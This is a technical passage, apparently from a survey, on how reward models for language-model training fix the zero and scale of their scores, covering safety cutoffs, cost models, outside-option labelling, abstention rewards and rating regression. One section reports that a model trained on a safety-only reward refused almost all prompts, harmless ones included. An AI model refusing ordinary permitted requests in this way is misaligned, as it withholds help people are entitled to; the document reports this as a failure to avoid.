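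On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe (precision), and the cutoff caught 55% of all unsafe responses (recall). But annotators wrote the safety prompts to provoke unsafe answers, whereas the cutoff took effect on untagged prompts. If the test set had the same mix of labels as the training data, 44% of its responses were unsafe, and the cutoff wrongly caught about 5% of the safe ones. With the same error rates, precision would be about 9% on ordinary prompts where only 1% of responses are unsafe. The error rates would also change if ordinary prompts had different offsets from the safety prompts.

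A small change in the safety model's offset could have a large effect on the reward for an answer near the cutoff. *Llama 2* includes an answer explaining how Ponzi schemes work and how organisers set them up, with a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. Before squeezing, these scores are −1.3 and 3.9, and the cutoff is −1.7. On an untagged prompt, the answer's reward would be 3.9. Lowering the safety model's offset by 0.42 would put the safety score just below the cutoff, and the reward would fall to −1.7.

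The switch also makes the helpfulness model's offset matter, because different models can score two responses to the same untagged prompt. A response below the safety cutoff gets a reward of at most −1.7. If the helpfulness model has an offset of −5 on that prompt, a good answer that would otherwise score 2 gets −3, so training favours an unsafe response just below the cutoff over the good answer.

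### Which steps fix the zero

Several other steps changed Llama 2's scores, but only one tied their zero to a judgement about safety.

| Step | Effect on the zero | Effect on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the comparison loss | None | Widens gaps between responses |
| Auxiliary safety loss | Pulls it towards the boundary between safe and unsafe | Affects it, because the loss depends on the size of each score |
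| Logistic function | None; a raw score of zero becomes 0.5 | Squeezes scores between 0 and 1 |
| Cutoff of 0.15 | None; it picks a point on the existing scale | None |
| Logit | None | Undoes the squeeze |
| Whitening | Sets one overall mean for the final rewards | Sets their overall spread |

The margin depended on annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen response was. A "significantly better" rating gave a larger margin, which trained the model to put a larger gap between the two scores. An offset added to both scores still cancels, because the loss depends only on the margin and the difference between the scores. Meta found that the margin made the helpfulness model's scores more extreme, and noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

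Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score squeezed between 0 and 1 is the probability that the response is preferred to one with a raw score of zero. It has no definite meaning until something fixes the zero, even though it looks like a probability of being safe. Meta applied the logit and whitening after the switch to make training more stable and to balance the rewards against the KL penalty. Whitening subtracts one number from all the rewards and divides the results by another, so it can't correct an error in the switch or change the order of two responses.

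The auxiliary loss trained the safety model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. It raised average accuracy on pairs only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but recall of unsafe responses at a cutoff of 0.5, which is a raw score of zero, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. We would expect this pattern if the loss fixed the offset of the scores, because offsets don't affect accuracy on pairs. The rise in recall is incomplete evidence, though, since lowering every score would also raise recall, and *Llama 2* gives no precision for this cutoff. The final safety model had the same accuracy of 64.5%, which suggests that Meta trained it with the auxiliary loss. If so, the 0.15 cutoff was well below the learned boundary, and it missed more unsafe responses but raised fewer false alarms than a cutoff of 0.5 would have.

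Meta also defended treating a single score as a measure of quality. Three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' average scores rose with the ratings. But this test doesn't show that one cutoff suits every prompt, because an average over many prompts can rise smoothly even if the prompts' offsets vary widely.

Another use of the safety model avoided the problem. Meta generated safer answers by adding an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to the prompt, and trained on the new answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original. Both answers were to the same question, so a shared offset wouldn't have affected the decision.

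### Safe RLHF's cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and self-harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The cost model returns a number C(x,y) that should be higher for more harmful responses. For a pair in which y⁺ is the more harmful response and y⁻ the less harmful one, the loss is

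loss = −log σ( C(x,y⁺) − C(x,y⁻) ) − log σ( s⁺ · C(x,y⁺) ) − log σ( s⁻ · C(x,y⁻) )

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones.

Dai and colleagues derive the label terms from the Bradley–Terry model by imagining a response y₀ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is then

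σ( C(x,y) − C(x,y₀) ) = σ( C(x,y) )

A label of "unsafe" counts as a win for y in this imaginary comparison, and a label of "safe" counts as a loss. Nobody has to write y₀. Every prompt has an imaginary response of this kind with the same cost of zero, which supplies the link between prompts that ordinary comparisons lack. (An outside option gives labellers a similar choice explicitly.)

Suppose both responses to a prompt are safe and have costs of −1 and −2. The comparison term is 0.31 and the two label terms add 0.44, for a total of 0.75. Adding an offset of 3 to both costs changes them to 2 and 1. The comparison term stays at 0.31, but the total rises to 3.75, so training pushes the costs back below zero.

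The labels also constrain the scale, but unanimous labels, like unanimous comparisons, constrain it only weakly. Starting in the second of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on squared costs with a coefficient of 0.01, which limits the size of the costs.

### A constraint on the average cost

Dai and colleagues first state the aim as maximising helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they constrain the average instead:

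maximise the average of R(x,y), subject to the average of C(x,y) ≤ −d

A multiplier λ enforces the limit −d on the average cost. The policy learns to maximise R − λC, while a separate update raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when it is below. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. For a single response, a cost of −3 means the cost model gives the "safe" label a probability of 95%.

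An average can hide dangerous responses. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. A stricter limit such as −3 makes this less likely, but its strictness depends on the scale of the costs, since halving every cost would make −3 much harder to reach.

Averaging also makes the constraint less sensitive to offsets than a filter on single responses would be. For a given λ, an offset in the cost does not change the optimal policy, just as with one reward model. It can affect training only through the average cost that controls λ. Offsets of 3 on one prompt and −3 on another cancel in this average if both prompts are equally common, but either could reverse a filter's decision. An average offset of b over the training prompts has the same effect as changing the limit from −d to −d − b.

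If the cost model were trained only on comparisons, b would be arbitrary, so λ might keep rising even if every response were safe, or fall towards zero while many were harmful. Dai and colleagues note that without the safety labels, their method reduces to subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. They tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable λ on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

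### Results

According to crowdworkers, the starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, and the final model, after three rounds, did so for 2.45%. The final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human comparisons, and 245 and 268 in GPT-4's. These improvements came from the whole procedure, including new comparisons in each round and prompts that researchers wrote to attack the latest model, so they don't isolate the effect of the learned zero.

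The cost models correctly identified the more harmful of two responses 74% to 76% of the time. They put responses on the correct side of zero 95.6% of the time in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two, after the attack prompts were added to the data. At that later accuracy, a filter with its cutoff at zero would misjudge about one response in seven.

Researchers disagree about whether the cost model needs comparisons as well as labels. Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for a classifier, because the comparison term must give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. It shows safe responses to which Safe RLHF's model gave costs of 0.80 and 0.70. The comparison term doesn't require positive costs,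 since −1 and −2 also satisfy it. But a network that can't fit all the data may fit more comparisons by getting some labels wrong.

### Tuning a cutoff or training a zero

A cutoff tuned after training is a single number, so it can correct an error that all prompts share but not errors that differ between prompts. In the example with the frozen program and the partner's messages, no cutoff could separate the harmless answers from the spying instructions once the offsets were added. Safe and unsafe labels for the four responses would have distinguished the original scores, which give a total label loss of 0.69, from the scores with offsets, which give 4.76.

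Labels can correct a prompt's level only where the network has seen similar prompts, and people set the boundary when they write the labelling rules. A trained zero also gives equal weight to the two kinds of error unless the developer changes the loss. Tuning a cutoff lets the developer decide how many harmless responses to lose to stop a harmful one. The two methods can be combined, and Meta apparently used both. With either method, the developer has to check the boundary again when the prompts change, because cutoffs can behave very differently on another dataset, as they did in the Poolwise tests.

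### Gates and filters in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use Safe RLHF's cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to prompts with images and keeps the constraint on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps zero as the line between harmless and harmful responses and requires its constraint to hold with high probability. Any such guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so its value depends on how accurately a score of zero separates harmless responses from harmful ones.

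*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) runs Safe RLHF for comparison and sets the limit according to the starting model. The limit is −4 for a Llama model, which already had a low average cost, and 0.8 for a Qwen model. A response with a cost of 0.8 is on the harmful side of the learned zero, with a 69% probability of the "unsafe" label. The limits therefore set how much each model should improve rather than a standard for what counts as safe.

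Alibaba's Qwen team used a switch like Llama 2's but based it on a safety classifier's labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this classifier, a guard model that labels responses as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detects refusals. The reward is the score from WorldPM, a reward model for helpfulness, unless the response is unsafe or a refusal. An unsafe response gets the lower of that score and −10, and a refusal gets the lower of that score and −5.

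An offset in WorldPM's scores can cancel the penalty, even though it can't change the guard's label. Suppose a safe answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and an unsafe answer 3. After the penalties, their rewards are 2, −5 and −10. With an offset of −15, the scores become −13, −14 and −12. These are already below the penalties, so the rewards equal the scores and the unsafe answer gets the highest reward. The penalties work as intended only while acceptable answers score well above −5.

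The Qwen team tested this reward on a four-billion-parameter model, with 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The table shows results without step-by-step reasoning, as judged by WildGuard, a separate guard model.

| Training reward | Safe responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| 1 for safe, 0 otherwise | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Helpfulness with the two penalties | 98.1% | 5.3% |

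Training on the safety reward alone made the model refuse almost everything. If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must have refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Training on the combined reward avoided this, although a stricter judge, a much larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5% of the resulting model's responses safe.

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it multiplied the helpfulness and safety scores, each between 0 and 1, instead of switching between them, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Safety is 1 for a response that follows the written content policy, between 0 and 1 for borderline cases, and 0 for a severe or definite violation, so such a violation earns no reward however helpful the response is.

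Multiplying helpfulness by safety requires both scores to have a meaningful zero. A response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, ahead of one with helpfulness 0.4 and safety 1, which gets 0.40. Adding 0.3 to both helpfulness scores changes the rewards to 0.60 and 0.70 and reverses the order. Bradley–Terry scores would therefore be unsuitable here without an anchor to fix their zero.

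Other recent systems take their safety score from a classifier or a judge with written instructions:

- *ThinkSafe* (2026) rewards a response with the probability that a guard model gives to the word "safe" rather than "unsafe".
- *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) asks a judge to score responses from 1 to 10 on a written scale, and sets thresholds of 0.60 for safety and task success.
- *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) asks a judge whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm, and can send uncertain cases to a second judge. Harmful responses that the first judge confidently passes never reach the second.

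A cutoff on these scores still needs testing. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) normalised scores from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to between −1 and 1 and grouped responses by score. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged safe rose sharply as scores approached zero and levelled off at about 90% above zero. This supports using a cutoff near zero rather than maximising the score, though some responses above the cutoff would still be unsafe.

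Anthropic counts errors to choose cutoffs for the filters that screen live conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate classifiers for what users write and what the model answers. Anthropic tried combinations of cutoffs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, while staying within limits on false alarms. One limit was an increase of at most half a percentage point on a set of ordinary conversations. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system, with a first check that uses little compute and a more thorough second one, and reports refusals during its first week of deployment. DeepSeek also uses a separate filter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that about 10%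 of the model's responses in a safety test were unsafe with the filter and more than 20% without it.

Even a classifier's boundary depends on whose rules it follows. The Qwen team introduced the "controversial" label because public safety datasets disagree about borderline cases. Developers can count those cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On a measure that combines precision and recall, the four-billion-parameter guard scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode on prompts from the Aegis dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode.

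## Reward models that can reject every answer

If every response to a prompt is harmless but too poor to use, best-of-n sampling still returns the least bad one. The developer can't detect this with a reward model trained on comparisons, because a labeller's choice between two excellent answers is recorded the same way as a choice between two useless ones.

A developer can tell that no response is good enough only if the reward has a zero that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Labellers can supply this zero by rejecting every response they are shown, or by comparing ordinary responses with one that declines to answer (an abstention).

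### An outside option for labellers

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option to each comparison, so a labeller can choose a response or reject them all. They borrow a model of choice from the economist Daniel McFadden. Each response has a utility u(x,y), and rejecting everything has a utility u₀(x), which depends on the prompt because people forgive small errors in a story more readily than in a factual answer. Rho and Lee write u₀(x) as C(x), but it measures people's tolerance and is not the arbitrary offset. The model adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each utility, and the labeller picks the option with the highest total.

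The reward is the difference between the two utilities:

r(x,y) = u(x,y) − u₀(x)

The outside option therefore scores zero on every prompt, like the imaginary boundary response in Safe RLHF. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, the choice probabilities are

P(first response) = e^r₁ / (1 + e^r₁ + e^r₂)

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, the weight of the outside option. The table applies these formulas to two pairs with the same one-point gap.

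| Pair | Better response chosen | Worse response chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good responses, scoring 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Two poor responses, scoring −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

Without the outside option, labellers would prefer the better response 73% of the time in both rows, and nobody could tell the rows apart.

Dividing the first formula by the second and taking logarithms gives

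r(x,y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject all)

Both probabilities are observable, so the data determine the scores themselves as well as the differences between them. Adding an offset to the responses' scores would change the predicted rate of rejection, so training would correct the offset. The loss after a rejection is log(1 + e^r₁ + e^r₂), which falls only when the scores fall. The scores' unit still depends on how noisy the choices are.

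A score of 1 now means the same odds of acceptance on every prompt, but not the same quality. If people are lenient about poems and strict about tax advice, a mediocre poem can outscore a good answer about tax. The scores therefore suit deciding whether to show a response better than selecting from a pool of responses to different prompts, if the developer wants the best responses overall.

### What the zero assumes

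The data must contain both rejections and acceptances. If labellers never reject responses to some kind of prompt, the loss keeps falling as the scores rise, as it does for pairs with a unanimous winner. Rho and Lee suggest that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough when rejections are very rare. When rejections are very common, the developer should improve the language model.

Rebalancing the dataset, as developers often do when one label is rare, would move the zero point of the scores here. Suppose labellers choose each of two responses 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time. Resampling the data so that each outcome makes up a third lowers every score by 1.5. A response that people prefer to rejection by three to one should score 1.1, but it would get −0.4 and look unacceptable.

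The formulas also assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds of choosing a response over rejecting them all don't depend on the other responses shown. Near-copies violate this assumption. Suppose people reject a response half the time when they see it alone, so its score should be 0. If they see two almost identical versions, anyone who dislikes one will dislike the other, so people will still reject both about half the time. The formula gives a rejection rate of only a third for two responses that score 0, so training lowers both scores to −0.69. Such similarity is likely because both responses in a pair often come from the same language model.

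Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation, and the available evidence partly supports them. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to judge sets of three answers, one of them from a model A. They then replaced an unrelated third answer with one from a close relative of A. Under independence, this should not change the odds between A's answer and the remaining one. Across all prompts, the log odds shifted against A by 0.10. Within prompts, where a reward model compares responses, the shift was 0.03 and could have been chance, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. The judges could not reject all three answers, so the size of the effect on a learned zero is unknown.

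A richer model could account for similarity between responses, but it needs different data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify how strongly people's reactions to two responses are correlated, but that asking people to pick the best of three responses can.

### Sampling in batches

A learned zero is most useful on hard prompts, where the language model rarely writes anything acceptable. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are bad, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly getting a positive score from the reward model. If the errors are independent, the chance of accepting a bad answer rises from 5% with one response to 81% with 32, because best-of-n picks the response with the largest error.

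Rho and Lee use their reward model in a procedure that can stop early or decline to answer:

1. Divide a budget of N responses into equal batches.
2. Generate one batch and score it.
3. Take the highest-scoring response from all the batches so far and compare its score with a cutoff.
4. Return the response if it clears the cutoff. Otherwise, generate the next batch.
5. If the budget runs out, abstain or return the best response found.

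A developer who mainly wants speed can keep the cutoff at zero. One who mainly wants reliability can raise it as the number of responses grows, to offset the growing chance of a lucky error. If F(s) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score s or less, the cutoff τ for N responses satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0)

The cutoff τ rises with the number of responses, N, so the best of N responses to a hard prompt scores above τ about as often as a single response scores above zero. In the experiment, τ was 0.26 for 4 responses, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

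To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each candidate prompt and tested whether fewer than 5% were acceptable. At their significance level, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of the 150 responses scores above zero. Because the test relies on the reward model's own scores, a prompt on which the model regularly overrates bad responses would never count as hard. The calibration would therefore leave out some of the most dangerous cases.

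### Results with simulated labellers

In their experiment, Rho and Lee trained a 270-million-parameter language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score from −1 to 1, and a positive score counted as acceptable. They used no human labellers. Instead, they simulated choices by adding Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to an outside option with a score of zero, and trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices. The labels were very noisy. By the formula above, a simulated labeller facing two continuations that both score −1 rejects both only 58% of the time.

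| Method, with a budget of 32 responses | Unacceptable responses passed | Acceptable responses withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, cutoff of zero | 210 of 387 (54%) | 74 of 1,613 (5%) |
| Two batches of 16, rising cutoff | 63 of 399 (16%) | 548 of 1,601 (34%) |
| Two batches of 16, cutoff of zero | 225 of 417 (54%) | 73 of 1,583 (5%) |

(Each row adds up to 2,000 responses, although Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts.)

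With a single response, the reward model passed 104 unacceptable responses. Using 32 doubled that number, even as average quality rose. The rising cutoff reduced false acceptances by 70%, but it also withheld 474 more acceptable responses than best-of-32 did, about three for every unacceptable one it stopped. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a medical chatbot that can pass questions to a person, but not for a writing assistant.

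Working in batches saved time but did not improve reliability. With the cutoff at zero, the average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, and unacceptable responses got through slightly more often. The gain in reliability came from the higher cutoff. A developer could also apply that cutoff to ordinary best-of-32 sampling, but Rho and Lee did not test this.

The experiments also did not compare the reward model with a Bradley–Terry model that uses a tuned cutoff. The simulated outside option had a true score of zero on every prompt, so the standard for accepting an answer never varied. The experiments show that a learned zero can support a stopping rule, but they did not test its main promise, a standard that adapts to each prompt.

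### Abstention as a competing response

A developer can avoid a constant cutoff by giving the abstention its own score. The system then abstains if

r(x, abstention) > r(x,y) for every other response y

All these scores share the prompt's offset, so it cancels. Comparing abstentions with answers also closes the gap that Monteiro Paes and colleagues described between refusals and helpful responses.

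In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built such comparisons for systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. They made six sets of ten passages for each of 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Three sets included the passage that supports the answer, and the other three left out that passage and everything else on its topic. Four language models answered from each set, producing 2,400 responses, and another language model labelled them.

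An attempted answer beat an abstention if the supporting passage was present (610 pairs) and lost to it if the passage was missing (347 pairs). Another 263 pairs compared two attempted answers on support from the passages, correctness and completeness. A model that always abstains, or never does, would get many of these pairs wrong.

Existing reward models can be very bad at this task. On ContextualJudgeBench, a general test of answers based on documents, Skywork-Reward-8B preferred the abstention in only 2% of the cases where the documents lacked the answer. Franzone and colleagues used DPO to train Ministral-8B, a general language model, on pairs from that benchmark and their own. After training, it preferred the abstention in 78% of these cases, up from 30%. When the documents did contain the answer, it preferred the answer 93% of the time, up from 74%, so it had not simply learned to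 always abstain. Each figure is based on roughly 50 pairs.

In the legal pairs where abstaining was the preferred response, the abstentions averaged 12 tokens and the answers 104, so a model could succeed by preferring short responses without checking the documents. Franzone and colleagues therefore rewrote many of the responses to balance their lengths. Training on the rewritten legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on their legal benchmark to 82%, compared with 62% for the original pairs.

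The test pairs went through the same rewriting, so part of this gain may come from the model recognising the style of the rewritten text. Where a good answer had beaten a short abstention, the rewriting also replaced the abstention with an invented answer. Abstentions in the legal data are therefore mostly winners, and the model has to learn mainly from ContextualJudgeBench when an answer should beat an abstention.

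Four language-model judges almost always agreed on whether a response was an abstention, but no legal experts checked the pairs. Franzone and colleagues tested only how existing responses were scored, not whether a legal assistant using these scores would abstain at the right times. The assistant's behaviour might also depend on how the abstention is worded, since a better-written one could score higher and replace more answers.

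Developers who set the reward for abstaining by hand also set how confident a model must be before it answers. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 50%. *TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This strengthens the incentive at both extremes, but the break-even point stays at 50%, where answering and abstaining both earn 0. To require 80% confidence, a developer could instead fix the reward for abstaining at 0.6.

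### Fixed zero or learned rejection

An outside option and a competing abstention can express the same decisions, because subtracting the abstention's score from every response's score puts the abstention at zero. A network may still learn one more easily than the other. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) compared them in a small model that picks an option from a list, such as the right queue for a support ticket, or abstains when no option fits. It is not a reward model, but ordinary training leaves the same kind of offset in its scores.

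ZeroPoint fixes the score of the empty answer at zero for every input. Each option has a depth a ≥ 0, which measures how well it fits, and its probability is proportional to e^(a/T) − 1. The empty answer has a constant weight e^b, and the model learns both T and b in training. It abstains when no depth exceeds T · log(1 + e^b), which is about 1.17 in the released version. Multiplying T and all the depths by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale of the depths remains free.

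Subtracting 1 in the weight means that an option with zero depth takes no probability from the empty answer. Rho and Lee's formula lacks this property. It predicts that people would reject a single response scoring −3 about 95% of the time, but a set of 32 such responses only 39% of the time. ZeroPoint reduces this effect but does not remove it, because poor options still have small positive depths. On one set of user requests, its rate of correct decisions fell from 90.5% with 20 options to 68.2% with 150.

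As Marín points out, fixing the zero can by itself change only the decision to abstain, not the choice among options. The table compares three output layers on the same frozen network, with results averaged over five random seeds. Only the first two were trained on examples in which no option fits. A "confident mistake" means choosing an option with a probability of at least 90% when none is right.

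| Output layer | Correct decisions | Correct option ranked first | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zero | 69.7% | 76.0% | 5.2% |
| Learned rejection class | 69.6% | 75.9% | 3.9% |
| Softmax over the options, with a probability cutoff | 61.3% | 75.9% | 28.9% |

The learned rejection class gives the empty answer a score that depends on the input, much like a competing abstention. It matched the fixed zero almost exactly, which suggests that the examples with no right answer mattered far more than whether the empty answer's score was fixed or learned. The fixed zero had a clearer advantage in an earlier prototype. It could partly detect when the right queue was absent, even if that queue had always been available during training, while the learned class did no better than chance. But the prototype also abstained on 69% of the tickets that had a correct queue.

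### Whether "acceptable" keeps its meaning

What a rejection means depends first on the instructions given to annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) lets annotators reject both responses, but only for egregious failures. If both responses follow the prompt without a critical error, annotators must pick one, even if both need work. A zero point learned from these rejections would separate terrible responses from the rest, so a system that used it as a cutoff would accept many mediocre answers.

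People also apply the same instructions differently. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators marked which of four replies were acceptable in each of 395 situations. At least one of them found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, but both did so in only 20. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average scores for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

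Such differences make a score of 0 ambiguous. If lenient labellers accept a response 88% of the time and strict ones 12%, an even mix accepts it half the time and its score is 0, although almost nobody is undecided about it. If strict labellers handle the medical prompts and lenient ones the poetry, the difference between the two groups becomes an offset between the two kinds of prompt. Assigning labellers to prompts at random would prevent that offset.

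Standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where users can mark both answers as bad. They kept only votes between models that did not change from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was similar when they followed the same voters over time, so a changing audience does not explain it. Controls for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts hardly reduced the trend. In 2024, the share of decisive votes won by the stronger model stayed flat, which means that people's standard for acceptance changed without a shift in their relative preferences.

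For the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% over about five months. Under the formula of Rho and Lee, with ties counted as acceptances, this is equivalent to lowering every score by 0.5. A response that scored 0.3 with the earlier voters would score −0.2 with the later ones. A reward model trained on both sets of votes would learn a zero between the two standards. If the prompts also changed over those months, the drift would become another offset between prompts.

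A fixed set of reference items can measure this drift. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Developers could do the same for a reward model by having labellers judge some of the same prompts and responses in every round.

Chen and colleagues also suggest asking labellers for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability. The forced choice would record which of two bad responses is better, which Rho and Lee's format doesn't record when a labeller rejects both. Developers shouldn't always remove the drift. If people now need better answers than they did a year ago, a system that decides whether to show a response should use the current standard.

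## Anchoring scores with ratings, cross-prompt comparisons and calibrated probabilities

The zero set by an outside option can mark a different level of quality for each prompt. To compare responses across prompts, developers need labels that put them on one scale. They can ask people to rate each response or to compare responses to different prompts. They can also add absolute labels to ordinary comparisons, or train on something with a natural zero and unit, such as whether a response is correct.

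### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

A regression reward model learns to reproduce ratings, usually by minimising the squared error (r − h)², where r is the model's score and h is the rating. Suppose two responses are rated 4 and 2, and the model's scores match. Adding 3 to both scores preserves the gap between them but raises the average squared error from 0 to 9, so the ratings fix the offset. They also fix the scale, since doubling the original scores to 8 and 4 raises the average squared error to 10.

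The resulting scores are expected ratings. If a model can't distinguish responses that people rate 4 from those they rate 2, its best prediction for both is 3, so its scores vary less than people's ratings. A cutoff of 3.5 may then reject many responses that people would rate 4.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could also declare that neither was valid, which might have supplied a zero point, but Wang and colleagues dropped those labels. The choices contained information that the ratings missed, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where both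 responses had the same helpfulness rating.

To use the strength of each preference, Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −m · log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with m = 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair with m = 1. Llama 2's margin loss instead subtracts m from the score gap. Suppose annotators called a response much better than its rival. If the model puts it one point ahead, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model puts it three points behind, they are 6.00 and 9.15. The scaled loss therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

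An offset cancels in both losses, but the scaled loss changes the unit because it gives strong preferences more weight. If three of four similar pairs strongly favour one kind of response and the fourth slightly favours the other, the ordinary loss gives a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, and the scaled loss gives log 9, or about 2.2.

For the combined model, Wang and colleagues trained first on helpfulness ratings and then with the scaled loss. The table shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

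| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry loss with a margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then scaled loss | 93.7% |
| Ratings, then scaled loss, then extrapolation | 94.1% |
| Scaled loss, then ratings | 92.2% |

Extrapolation moves the weights further in the direction the scaled loss had already moved them. The separately collected preferences mattered, since replacing them with pairs derived from the ratings gave only 92.9%. But Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not be reliable.

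After the second stage, scores were also no longer tied to the rating scale. The ratings-only model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, but the final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A response scoring −15 was equally likely to be preferred or rejected. The scaled loss does not keep scores near the ratings, and keeping the rating loss in the second stage would counter the drift. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data with an absolute cutoff, and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

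The drift did no visible harm when Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning. They used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and subtracted a baseline from each response's score. The baseline was the mean score of three other responses to the same prompt, so the subtraction cancels the offset. The resulting model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, up from 55.7 before training. Training with PPO, which uses a learned baseline, produced a score of 58.6. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline, although REINFORCE also used four times as many responses per training step.

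### Lenient and strict raters

A rating reflects the rater's leniency as well as the response's quality. If a strict rater gives two responses 3 and 1, a more lenient one might give them 4 and 2. In this dataset each annotator rated both responses to a prompt, so leniency added roughly the same amount to both ratings. This offset is part of the labels, so a squared-error loss trains the model to reproduce it.

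Each prompt had three to five annotators. Averaging three independent raters cuts the spread of the offset from rater leniency by a factor of about 1.7. Dropping outliers helps when one rater is unusual, but not when a prompt gets three lenient raters. As with an outside option, assigning raters to prompts at random keeps the remaining leniency from becoming a lasting offset between subjects. Developers can estimate each rater's leniency from prompts that several people rated and subtract it, except where raters reached the end of the scale and gave everything a 4.

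The main drawback of this approach is that it needs extra annotators. Wang and colleagues also discarded the 10% of tasks on which annotators' preferences differed most, and the 22% with no clear overall preference. Putting the high-disagreement tasks back lowered the combined model's accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%.

### Comparing answers to different questions

A comparison between responses to different prompts depends on both offsets. If a labeller compares response y₁ to prompt x₁ with response y₂ to prompt x₂, the predicted probability that y₁ wins is

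σ( r(x₁,y₁) + C(x₁) − r(x₂,y₂) − C(x₂) )

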